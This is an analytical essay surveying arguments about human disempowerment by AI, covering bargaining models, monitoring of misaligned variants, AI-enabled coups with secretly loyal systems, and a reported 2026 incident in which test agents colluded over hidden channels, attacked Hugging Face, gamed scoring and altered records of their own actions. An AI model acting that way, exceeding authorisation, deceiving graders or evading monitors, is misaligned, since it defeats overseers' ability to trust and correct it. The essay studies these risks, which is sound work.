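| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity it would keep without people |
| γ | The cost people can impose if there is no deal, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight it gives to people's welfare instead of its own goal |

If an AI with α = 0 makes a deal, people cooperate and it produces κ(1 − *x*). Without a deal it could use all the resources, but it would produce only κθ, and people could destroy a further κγ. It therefore prefers the deal only if 1 − *x* > θ − γ, or equivalently *x* < 1 − θ + γ. This limit is people's total leverage, where 1 − θ comes from what the AI would lose without their help and γ comes from the damage they could do.

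People's welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are for them. Before AI, *x* and *s* were both 1, so welfare was about 0.63. People reach that level again when *sx* = 1, which requires a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, they need a share of 0.2. Exchange alone can keep them at their old level only if 0.2 is below 1 − θ + γ. When γ is zero, that becomes impossible once θ passes 0.8.

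The table below works through some cases. It assumes that people need a share of 0.05 simply to keep working.

| θ | γ | Most the AI would give | People's welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 0.44 |

In the third row, people stay above their old level because they could destroy 15% of the AI's maximum output. In the last row, the AI has become ten times as capable, but people can still do only the same absolute amount of damage, which is now 1.5% of its maximum output. Mohseni doesn't count the third row as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

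The AI's capability cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both what the AI gets from a deal and what it gets without one. Even a very capable AI would have a reason to pay people well if it could not run its power stations without them, while a much weaker AI that could manage alone would have no such reason. Competition between AI systems to work with people could raise people's share only as far as the limit.

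The condition shows only that an acceptable deal exists. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people just enough to keep them working or to match what they would get if talks failed, whichever is higher. If people would keep only half their pre-AI welfare after failed talks, the deal would give them that same half, about 0.32, even if the AI depended on them completely.

Mohseni also traces an illustrative path on which *s* is 3 and the AI's independence and bargaining power both rise. Exchange could in principle protect people on this path until θ reaches 0.67, but they fall below their old level when θ is only about 0.34 because the AI's bargaining power has grown so much. If this path is at all realistic, people could lose out long before AI could manage without them.

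### How much alignment would replace leverage

If the AI is fully independent, people cannot hurt it, and it has all the bargaining power, then anything people get beyond their disagreement point must come from its concern for them. The AI will increase their share as long as it values the next small amount more as welfare for people than as progress toward its own goal. That amount would bring the AI κ units of its own goal, which it weights by 1 − α. If people are exactly at their old level, the same amount would add *s*/e units to their welfare, which the AI weights by α. The two weighted values are equal when α = κ/(κ + *s*/e).

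With *s* = 5, the required alignment rises from about 0.84 when κ is 10 to about 0.98 when κ is 100, because an AI that could do more with the resources gives up more by leaving them to people. If *s* rises in proportion to κ, the required alignment stays the same however capable the AI becomes, because people need an ever smaller share. It stays at about 0.84 if *s* is always half of κ, as in the first case, and at about 0.73 if *s* always equals κ.

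These numbers depend on the model's units for the two payoffs, so 0.84 does not mean that an AI must behave well 84% of the time. The direction of change is more meaningful than the exact values. A fairer split of the gains would help only a little. When *s* = 5, the required alignment is still at least 0.76 for κ = 10 and 0.97 for κ = 100 under any bargaining rule.

An AI might also learn to care about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as how satisfied they say they are. Mohseni shows that this lowers the AI's effective alignment in the bargain. If an AI has α = 0.9 but its stand-in tracks real welfare with a fidelity of 0.5, it bargains like an AI with α = 0.82, which would no longer be enough when κ is 10. So the problem Christiano describes with measurable targets makes the problem he describes with influence-seeking somewhat worse.

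The problem gets harder if people also want to be able to correct the AI. Suppose that control has a weight of 0.2 in their welfare and that no amount of extra wealth would make up for losing all of it. If they would use their control to correct the AI 20% of the time, an AI that fully achieves its goal when left alone needs an α of at least 0.5 to accept this. If they would correct it 80% of the time, it needs at least 0.8. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Unlike the earlier result, this holds even if the AI's goals are modest.

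An AI that no longer needs people could leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would then lose nothing. Their position would worsen only if the AI wanted things they have, such as land and energy, which it could get without violence by outbidding them.

### Why misaligned variants could spread

Companies copy, modify and retire AI systems all the time, so the alignment of today's systems might not last. Mohseni models this as a population of variants, each of which grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave a certain share of their resources to people, while misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch some misaligned variants and take away part of their resources. Misaligned variants spread if the share they lose to monitors on average is smaller than the share aligned variants leave to people.

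For example, suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of what those have, the expected sanction is 15%, so misaligned variants spread. If monitors take 60% instead, the expected sanction is 30%, and misaligned variants die out. The more aligned variants leave to people, the bigger the advantage of a variant that leaves nothing, so the sanction has to be heavier.

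If the monitors are AI systems from the population they watch, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. In the case with a 30% sanction, misaligned variants take over if they make up more than a third of the population and disappear if they make up less. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.

"Sanction" is used broadly here to include a developer retiring a model or a customer canceling a subscription. This makes the result less gloomy for the present, since AI companies mostly copy the models that customers pay for, and a model that openly served its own ends would lose customers. Selection by developers is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. The assumption that variants grow by keeping resources would fit better if AI-run businesses could reinvest their profits in more copies of themselves.

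### What the model assumes

Mohseni derives what would follow if AI became independent, but assumes that it will become independent as its capability grows. For θ to reach 1, AI would have to do all the work people do, and robots would have to build and maintain the supply chain for computing. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, θ could stay below 1 indefinitely. Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, its bargaining power grows, people have more to lose from a failed bargain, and the losses they can impose on it shrink relative to its output.

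The claim that alignment must become almost perfect rests on a further premise, that the AI's goals are insatiable. Extra resources must keep becoming more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable, faster than they become more valuable to people. Mohseni tested how much this matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. With insatiable goals, about 42% of them required near-perfect alignment, meaning an α of at least 0.9. When the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability, none did. (The percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the settings, so they say nothing about how likely either case is.)

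The premise that an AI's goals would be insatiable seems to be the weaker of the two main premises. Companies train most AI systems on tasks that come to an end, and a system that has fixed a bug has no obvious reason to seek more computing power. But some goals are open-ended, such as "increase this company's profits", which many owners would choose.

The argument also doesn't need the premise to hold for every system. Suppose several AIs each give some of their resources to people and grow by using the rest. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources of its own falls short of the required alignment, people's share eventually falls to or below the level that only just restores their old welfare. The well-aligned AIs give more and so grow more slowly, and they control a smaller and smaller share of the resources.

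### What AI systems have done so far

Researchers have better evidence that AI systems seek high scores than that they seek resources. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to do well on tasks. Some write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and some play down flaws in their work. This behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but it increasingly looks like a general motive to do well in training and evaluation. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, warns, much as Christiano does, that developers who train away visible score-seeking may end up with influence-seeking that is hard to detect.

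AI agents' attempts to get high scores became much more ambitious in July 2026. OpenAI was running a difficult cybersecurity test in which thousands of agents were supposed to work separately, under weaker safeguards than its public products have. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to the company for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

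The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so stealing them does not seem to have been the main motive. They believed that the scoring software would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. Some altered the records of their own actions, and the investigators found such alterations in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI's version of the scoring software never checked how the answers were obtained, so the effort did not raise the agents' scores.

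*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some agents went beyond their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. This is the part of the incident closest to the behaviour Omohundro predicted. It also suggests that an agent with a limited goal can seek a lot of resources if it is never sure that it has succeeded. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but many had impossible tasks. About 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

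The agents cooperated better than one might expect from separate systems. One handed out around a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest. This doesn't fit the idea of an AI that protects itself above all, but it matters for bargaining, since many copies have far more leverage if they act as one party. However, the agents sometimes ignored each other's requests and interfered with each other's work.

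Thorstad argued against assuming that advanced systems will lack moral understanding. The incident supports him on that point, but it is less reassuring about whether such systems will be motivated to act on their understanding. Agents generally recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to get a solution. Ignoring the rules of a test is still far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

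Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression of a distance that is hard to measure. The scale, cooperation and deception were all new. But the agents did not try to become useful to anyone or to make anyone depend on them, which is how an AI would gain leverage in Christiano's account. The incident is better evidence for the path that starts with a hidden operation inside an AI company than for Christiano's.

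There are also reasons not to generalise too far. The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI did, and found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it.

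However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of similar behaviour across all the major AI companies. Deployment conditions seem to make a large difference. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This supports Thorstad's point that designers' choices matter, although a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs millions of agents.

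In Mohseni's terms, the agents had almost no independence. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face shut them out of its systems on July 13. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19 and later quarantined the main model. It could have acted much earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what those messages meant.

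## The view that power would pass to the people who control AI

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because it controlled the computers they ran on. Several researchers expect that if companies keep this kind of control, and AI systems reliably do what the people running them want, those few people will gain the power that everyone else loses. An obedient AI workforce would give rulers and chief executives a much better disagreement point, meaning they would have far more left if everyone else stopped cooperating.

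### How a few people could gain power slowly

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes the slow version in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for people choosing a career. She worries that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6% of world GDP.

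Hadshar attributes much of this concentration of power to automation. It weakens a government's financial reason to look after its citizens, as Drago and Laine argue, and it also lets small groups carry out very large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that the work is at least acceptable, but they wouldn't have to persuade an AI workforce. Power also becomes more concentrated at the top of each organisation as AI replaces its staff.

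*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* adds that competition between AI companies would not prevent this. Competition might move profits from AI developers to chip makers or to businesses that use AI, but the profits would still go to owners of capital, and far fewer people own substantial capital than work for a living.

A widening lead in capability could concentrate power further. If one company automated AI research first, its systems could help build better ones, which would speed up the research again. No company seems to have had such a lead by mid-2026. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. But if research ran ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

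About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a company with even a temporary monopoly on AI that replaces workers might earn trillions. In an extreme case, one country or company could outgrow everyone else. If it started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of the total after about 20 years. Hadshar regards this scenario as speculative, since the leader would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

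Most people would have an interest in stopping this concentration of power, but they would have to notice it first. Companies and governments may develop AI in secret, events may move too fast to follow, and people may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. Hadshar considers these obstacles the least studied part of the problem and doubts that they would be enough on their own to concentrate power.

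She uses an invented company, Apex AI, to show how the parts could combine. In 2029 its systems become as good as human scientists at AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

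The president in this story keeps the legal power to block the merger but loses the means of getting a second opinion. That loss is the least plausible part of the story. Six council members have no stake in Apex and some reason to distrust it, so they would probably ask a rival company to check the forecasts. The scenario works only if no rival has AI good enough to find the bias, or if the rival wants the merger too, as it does here.

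Elections could continue while power shifts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters choosing whichever candidate offers the best material benefits and being fairly content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

### Seizing a country with an AI workforce

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine a faster and more deliberate route, in which a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company uses advanced AI to take over a country.

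Coups have always depended on how people outside the plot respond. In 1967 sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Groups this small succeed when the rest of the army does not resist, whether from confusion, fear of bloodshed or a belief that the plotters have already won. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because a plotter there needs the cooperation of many people whose professional norms require them to refuse.

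The first danger in the coup report is that leaders could replace these people with AI loyal only to the leaders themselves. A head of state might push for military systems that put the leader's orders ahead of the law.

Loyal AI would also free dictators from having to choose between loyalty and talent. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that the generals who are best at winning wars are also the best placed to mount a coup, so dictators usually prefer loyal subordinates to talented ones and govern badly as a result. AI could let dictators watch their subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending, or replace them altogether.

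A ruler who replaces his subordinates with AI comes to depend on whoever built it. A second danger is secret loyalty, in which AI systems appear to serve the law or the government while working for someone else. A chief executive could tell an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors without any other human knowing. Armies might then buy robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Researchers have already trained AI systems to have hidden objectives, though Hadshar describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors' ability to detect more sophisticated ones depends partly on how much access companies give the auditors.

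A few officials or executives could also keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain enough power to stage a coup.

An open coup gives people a definite event to resist, which the slow route does not. Each can also make the other easier, since a company that had grown very rich could more readily attempt a coup, and a leader who seized a government could use it to get richer.

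In a post announcing the coup report, Davidson and colleagues compare an AI-enabled coup with a takeover by AI. In both cases someone builds superhuman AI that then seizes power, for a small group in a coup and for itself in a takeover. People living through either might be unable to tell which was happening, and *New 80k problem profile* reports the complaint that most scenarios would involve some of both. Plotters would have the same difficulty, and they might not dare to use an AI they suspected of having its own aims, because it could turn on them.

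### How likely Forethought's newsletter makes it

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 under the name nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that these routes end with fewer than 25 people controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the chance from these routes at about 12%.

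The 23% figure is mostly judgement. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, of narrower questions. Breaking a guess into parts can show where people disagree, but it adds no evidence, and small changes in the parts can change the total a lot. For example, a route that requires four steps has about a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance, and a 24% chance if each step has a 70% chance. The author's ranges are wide, and the figure is better read as "far from negligible" than as a measurement.

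The relative sizes are more informative, because the author explains them. Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and in the other, a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by company heads add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

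That argument works only if the government still has leverage over the company and can tell when to use it. In the Apex story, the government gets its analysis from the company it is supposed to restrain, so a reader who found that story plausible should raise the 8% estimate. Hadshar points out that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

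### Why Davidson expects owners to stay in control

Kulveit and colleagues claim that everyone could lose influence, including the people at the top. Tom Davidson, who coauthored the coup report, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after spending a couple of days on the theory. He finds it convincing that most people could lose power, but he doesn't see why the last few people holding it would lose it too, unless their AI were misaligned.

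He first argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't obviously change this, since a person can compete perfectly well by letting AI make money for them without supervision. If AI systems did earn wages, people could quickly make more computer chips to run more of them, and the extra AI workers might drive pay down to little more than their running costs. Governments could also tax whatever was left. If AI systems earned 60 out of every 100 units of income, a 50% tax on that income would still leave people with 70.

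People with money would also decide what sells. AI might produce most films and articles, but people would choose among them. If AI companions or entertainment were ruining some people's lives, others would see this and be less likely to use those products, and would copy people who were doing well instead.

Davidson's main argument is that leaders would agree among themselves to slow down. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If alignment is solved, each of them can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser whether current policies will make them lose power. He thinks they would ask and get a clear warning. They could then reach an agreement because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate and keep to it. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment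 is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Applying that ratio to Forethought's 23% gives about 2%, although this multiplies one rough guess by another.

He also does not regard handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. In his view, people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens to them. He thinks society could deal with many of these problems as they appear.

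### Property, and whose orders AI follows

Kulveit replied that owning capital is less secure than it looks. During radical economic change, investors may struggle to hold a share of everything that turns out to be valuable. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them, so the plan makes people rely on the state even more.

Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but people with jobs can still live on their wages if their savings disappear, while a pensioner whose pension disappears may have nothing. If everyone lived on capital or state payments, a single confiscation would do much more damage, so the threat of one would give a government more leverage.

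Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership or office would continue to give people real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings could influence what was collected and spend the money, but today's king can do neither. English kings noticed they were losing power, however, and some resisted. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. This history suggests that owners who see what is happening will fight, which supports Davidson's argument, but that they may lose to whoever commands the soldiers.

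More fundamentally, Davidson and Kulveit disagree about what "aligned" means. Davidson pictures AI that serves particular people, while Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution. A president with such systems might sign whatever they produced, but the systems would have no duty to protect the president's personal power. If they served the president personally instead, the country would have changed from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which officials and citizens would presumably resist.

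Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's declared purpose of protecting its people. The second question seems easier to answer, because institutions have many declared purposes. An AI that helps a finance ministry meet its budget may harm people the budget leaves out. The first question is harder for Kulveit, at least where a few leaders can change the AI's instructions, because the argument then requires those leaders to prefer not to change them.

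Some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI systems do as they please afterwards. Once a few leaders made such deals, others would have to make similar ones to keep up. Even if all the leaders wanted to slow down, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains from doing so, and there might be no obviously fair division. Truthful advice would not help with either problem, because these leaders already know what they are risking.

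Davidson's own attempt at the best case for the theory is similar. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt the leaders' systems for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned and very profitable to use. People come to accept AI spending some resources on its own projects, and to prefer advisers that don't talk about the long-term downsides. The few who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

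### Knowing how to build AI that shuts down when asked

Some researchers sympathetic to Kulveit argue that people could lose power permanently even after developers learn to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked. Such AI would broadly try to do what its owners want, and it would not try to prevent shutdown, though it might get in the way by accident. The argument doesn't assume that developers would build every system this way, but where they did, the owners would have an effective veto for as long as they were able and willing to use it.

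The people who control AI systems might deliberately give up the power to shut them down. An owner who had become attached to an AI, or believed that it had moral rights, might consider shutdown a kind of killing. A board might remove the off switch because each member feared that hackers or other members would use it. A parliament could give AI systems a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily, and later find no lawful way to reverse the decision.

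Perhaps more often, the owners would still have the switch, but using it would do them too much harm, either because nobody could do the AI's work by hand any more or because of competition. A company that paused its AI to correct it would lose business to rivals that never paused, so over time the surviving companies would be the ones whose owners didn't interfere.

The owners could all avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but each would do best if the others paused while it carried on. Davidson answers that leaders face this choice repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who cheats and cooperation can last. This works if a company that falls a month behind can catch up, but not if a month's lead is enough to win permanently, because the others would have no later chance to punish the winner. Whether cooperation can last therefore depends largely on whether AI research speeds up in the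 way Hadshar describes.

The argument shows that people could control each machine without controlling the whole economy, but it is weaker at showing that their loss of influence would be permanent. They could still recover it as long as the off switches work and they might one day coordinate. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that coordination would keep failing until the switches also stopped working. Competition might make the switches stop working by favouring systems that happen to interfere with shutdown, or by pushing someone to build a more powerful system on which the switch fails.

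### When ownership stops being control

The trustees of a hypothetical pension fund with 200,000 members hire an AI system to choose investments, vote at shareholder meetings and negotiate with other funds' AI systems. The members legally own all the assets. The fund earns 8% a year, but the trustees can no longer understand why.

Trustees do not lose control just because they cannot explain the AI manager's decisions, since few could have explained a human trader's either. They can still check that the pensions arrive, and they can move the money. Suppose the AI manager could earn 8% a year and a simple fund that the trustees understand would earn 5%. The AI manager could then cost members up to 3 percentage points a year, through high fees or votes that benefit its developer, before the trustees would do better to leave. If most growth moves to businesses that only AI managers can find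 and value, and the simple fund earns 1%, that margin rises to 7 points, even though the trustees' legal rights have not changed.

The trustees also have to know that the margin is being used. The effects of thousands of shareholder votes are harder to check than returns, so Davidson's truthful advisers would help most with the votes. The trustees could have systems from three unrelated developers review the same votes, then look for disagreements between the reviews, without having to understand every vote themselves. Three advisers built on one underlying model would be much less useful, because they might share a bias.

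If the trustees lost control, who gained it would depend on what the manager served. A manager that favoured its developer would add to the power of a few executives by giving them control of 200,000 people's savings, as Hadshar fears. A manager that pursued only the fund's written target might support companies that were replacing the members at work or buying up land they needed, even though no person had chosen that result. This is closer to Kulveit's fear. A manager that understood and served the members' wishes would leave them little to complain about, but they would need an independent way to check that they had such a manager.

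Davidson's argument therefore applies much better to large owners than to small ones. A founder with a majority stake can change an AI system's instructions, hire competitors to audit it and dismiss the executives who run it. Someone with a 1/200,000 share of a pension fund never controlled the fund, and has had influence mainly as a worker and a voter. Ownership gives that person an income at best, and only for as long as courts enforce their property rights. Davidson largely accepts this, since he expects economic power to become much more concentrated among humans.

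The trustees could test whether they were still able to replace their manager by moving a tenth of the fund to a different one every few years. They would learn whether the first manager handed over the assets and records, how much the move cost, and whether anyone outside the first manager's company could still do the job.

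## The view that trade, law and rivalry would protect people

The trustees of the pension fund had some leverage over their AI manager as long as they could take the money elsewhere. Some more hopeful writers expect this kind of leverage to protect people even from an AI that is much stronger than people and doesn't care about them. Such an AI might still buy what it could steal, or obey a law it could break, because it would gain more that way. These writers' arguments don't require AI to be obedient or kind, but most require that it lose something when people do badly.

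### Four games against a stronger AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks when a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare would stop short of taking everything. In his example, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. He starts with a government that can punish the AI, then weakens people's position step by step.

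In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and impose a penalty such as a fine or a cut in its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without punishment, but it prefers trade to theft with punishment. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do only if they lose less by punishing it than by ignoring it. For example, if people would lose 10 by ignoring a theft and 4 by punishing it, the AI buys the zinc, but it steals if they would lose 15 by punishing it.

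Thompson points out that people may sensibly tolerate small harms, as societies tolerate some crime. This is less reassuring when power shifts gradually, because small losses add up. Suppose an AI steals 3 units of wealth at a time, and punishing each theft would use up 4. People who decided case by case would let a hundred thefts go unpunished and lose 300 units. They could avoid this by committing in advance to punish every theft, if the AI believed them.

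In the second game, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas, and the game repeats. If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The AI can instead "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the period when it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in every period by skimming. Its patience, δ, is the value it puts on a unit next period compared with a unit now. It skims if

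δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. Taking everything then brings the AI 4 more than skimming in the first period and 4 less in every later one, so it skims if δ is at least 0.5. Either way, it never pays for the zinc, because people can no longer force it to.

In the third game, people cannot leave for a rival AI, because a single AI rules or the rivals collude. But the AI's income depends on what people produce, and they produce less if it takes everything. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest, and used it to explain why a settled ruler taxes people instead of plundering them as a passing bandit would. The same inequality applies, with *T* as the tax. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that AI designed to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers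 favour, could be more predatory if it became powerful.

An AI that expects to last a long time may still be impatient, though. If it could double its resources every year by investing them elsewhere, a unit next year would be worth half a unit now, so δ would be 0.5. If it could triple them, δ would be about 0.33, and in the example it would take everything.

In the fourth game, people move first and the AI has only one chance to take anything. The AI would steal a large stock of zinc, so people produce only enough to live on and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 to the AI, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 4. The AI pays if it values zinc delivered after the delay at least 4/5 as much as zinc delivered immediately. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence. The idea comes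 from research on how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with bandits.

Thompson describes each game as worse for people than the one before, yet a patient AI pays the market price in the fourth game and never does in the second or third. The weak point in this argument is its reliance on people's threat to stop working, since an AI strong enough to take their zinc might also be able to force them to mine it. Thompson considers slavery as a version of the third game and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these raised output enough, so people could apparently be enslaved and still avoid his worst outcome.

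That worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything it can, requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no rival to turn to, and the AI is impatient. If each had an independent 50% chance, all three would hold 12.5% of the time. They are probably not independent, because an AI strong enough to ignore every government is also more likely to have outgrown its rivals. Still, Thompson has a good answer to anyone who argues that an AI's power and misalignment are enough to lead to catastrophe.

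### How much rivalry can add

Competition between AI systems could get people better terms as well as limit theft. If several systems wanted to work with people, they might bid against each other. Mohseni works out how far the bidding would go when the AIs don't care about people and people can work with only one of them.

Suppose each AI would produce 95 units with all the resources and no human help, and 100 with help. Its independence, θ, is then 0.95. An AI that wins people's cooperation by leaving them 3% of the resources produces 97, so a losing bidder, which produces only 95, would gain by offering 4%. The bidding stops at 5%, where the winner does no better than the losers. In general, competition can raise people's share only to 1 − θ, because it doesn't make AI systems need human help more. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might not bid against each other.

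In a rich enough economy, a 5% share might be plenty. On Mohseni's assumptions, it would restore people's welfare to its level before AI if AI had made resources twenty times as productive when people use them. At θ = 0.99, people could get at most 1%, and resources would have to become a hundred times as productive. People also compete with each other, so if an AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal.

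### Comparative advantage

Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligent AI would want human zinc miners. Comparative advantage is the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. The economics writer Noah Smith makes the fullest case for this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay he published in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. He argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at every task.

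In his example, a human doctor keeps her job even though an AI is five times better at it. She produces $200 of value in a one-hour appointment. A certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 as a doctor in the same appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If there is only enough computing for one of the two jobs, the total is highest when the AI does the engineering and she sees the patient, which produces $2,200. Using the AI as the doctor would produce $1,000, plus whatever small amount she could produce at something else.

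This works because computing is scarce. Suppose competing companies can supply more computing at $500 per appointment. Patients can now buy $1,000 worth of care for $500, so they will pay the human doctor no more than $100 for care worth a fifth as much. If the price of computing falls to $10, her fee falls to $2, which is too little to live on even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine.

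Smith answers this objection by arguing that abundant AI would make society richer and that a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting AI from those uses would mean giving up more value. If average income reached $10 million, a haircut might sell for $300 and a doctor's appointment for $2,000. This is possible, but the doctor's fee depends on the value of the last unit of computing, which may be far less than the value of the best use. If the supply of computing grows faster than the valuable uses for it, the fee falls even as society gets richer.

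In his clarifications, Smith concedes that he meant to describe a possible future, and that it depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Computing power may be such a limit, because chip factories are very hard and expensive to build. Energy isn't one, since people need it too, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. He also stresses that wages don't fall to zero in Korinek and Suh's model of collapsing wages.

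Critics doubt that comparative advantage is enough to protect people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that it rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very strong. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it says nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Mohseni makes the same point in terms of bargaining. Comparative advantage means that people add something, so θ stays below 1, but what they add must also be worth more than the share they need.

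### Living under the same law

The economist Robin Hanson offers a version of the hopeful view that would hold even if nobody wanted human work. He argued in 2009 that people should worry more about sharing laws with future machines than about sharing values with them. Someone choosing a country to retire to, for example, would want its people to respect property and wouldn't much care how they answer surveys about values. Hanson expects people to be like those retirees once machines are vastly more capable than they are. They would have few skills to sell, but the economy would be so rich that the income from what they own could buy a comfortable life.

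AI systems would have a reason to respect this property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves. An AI that saw a court give a pensioner's shares to a stronger party might worry about its own. But legal systems have often protected one group's property and not another's. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because nobody could recover a loan from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons. The confiscations damaged other people's trade, as Hanson's argument would predict, but the Inquisition continued them.

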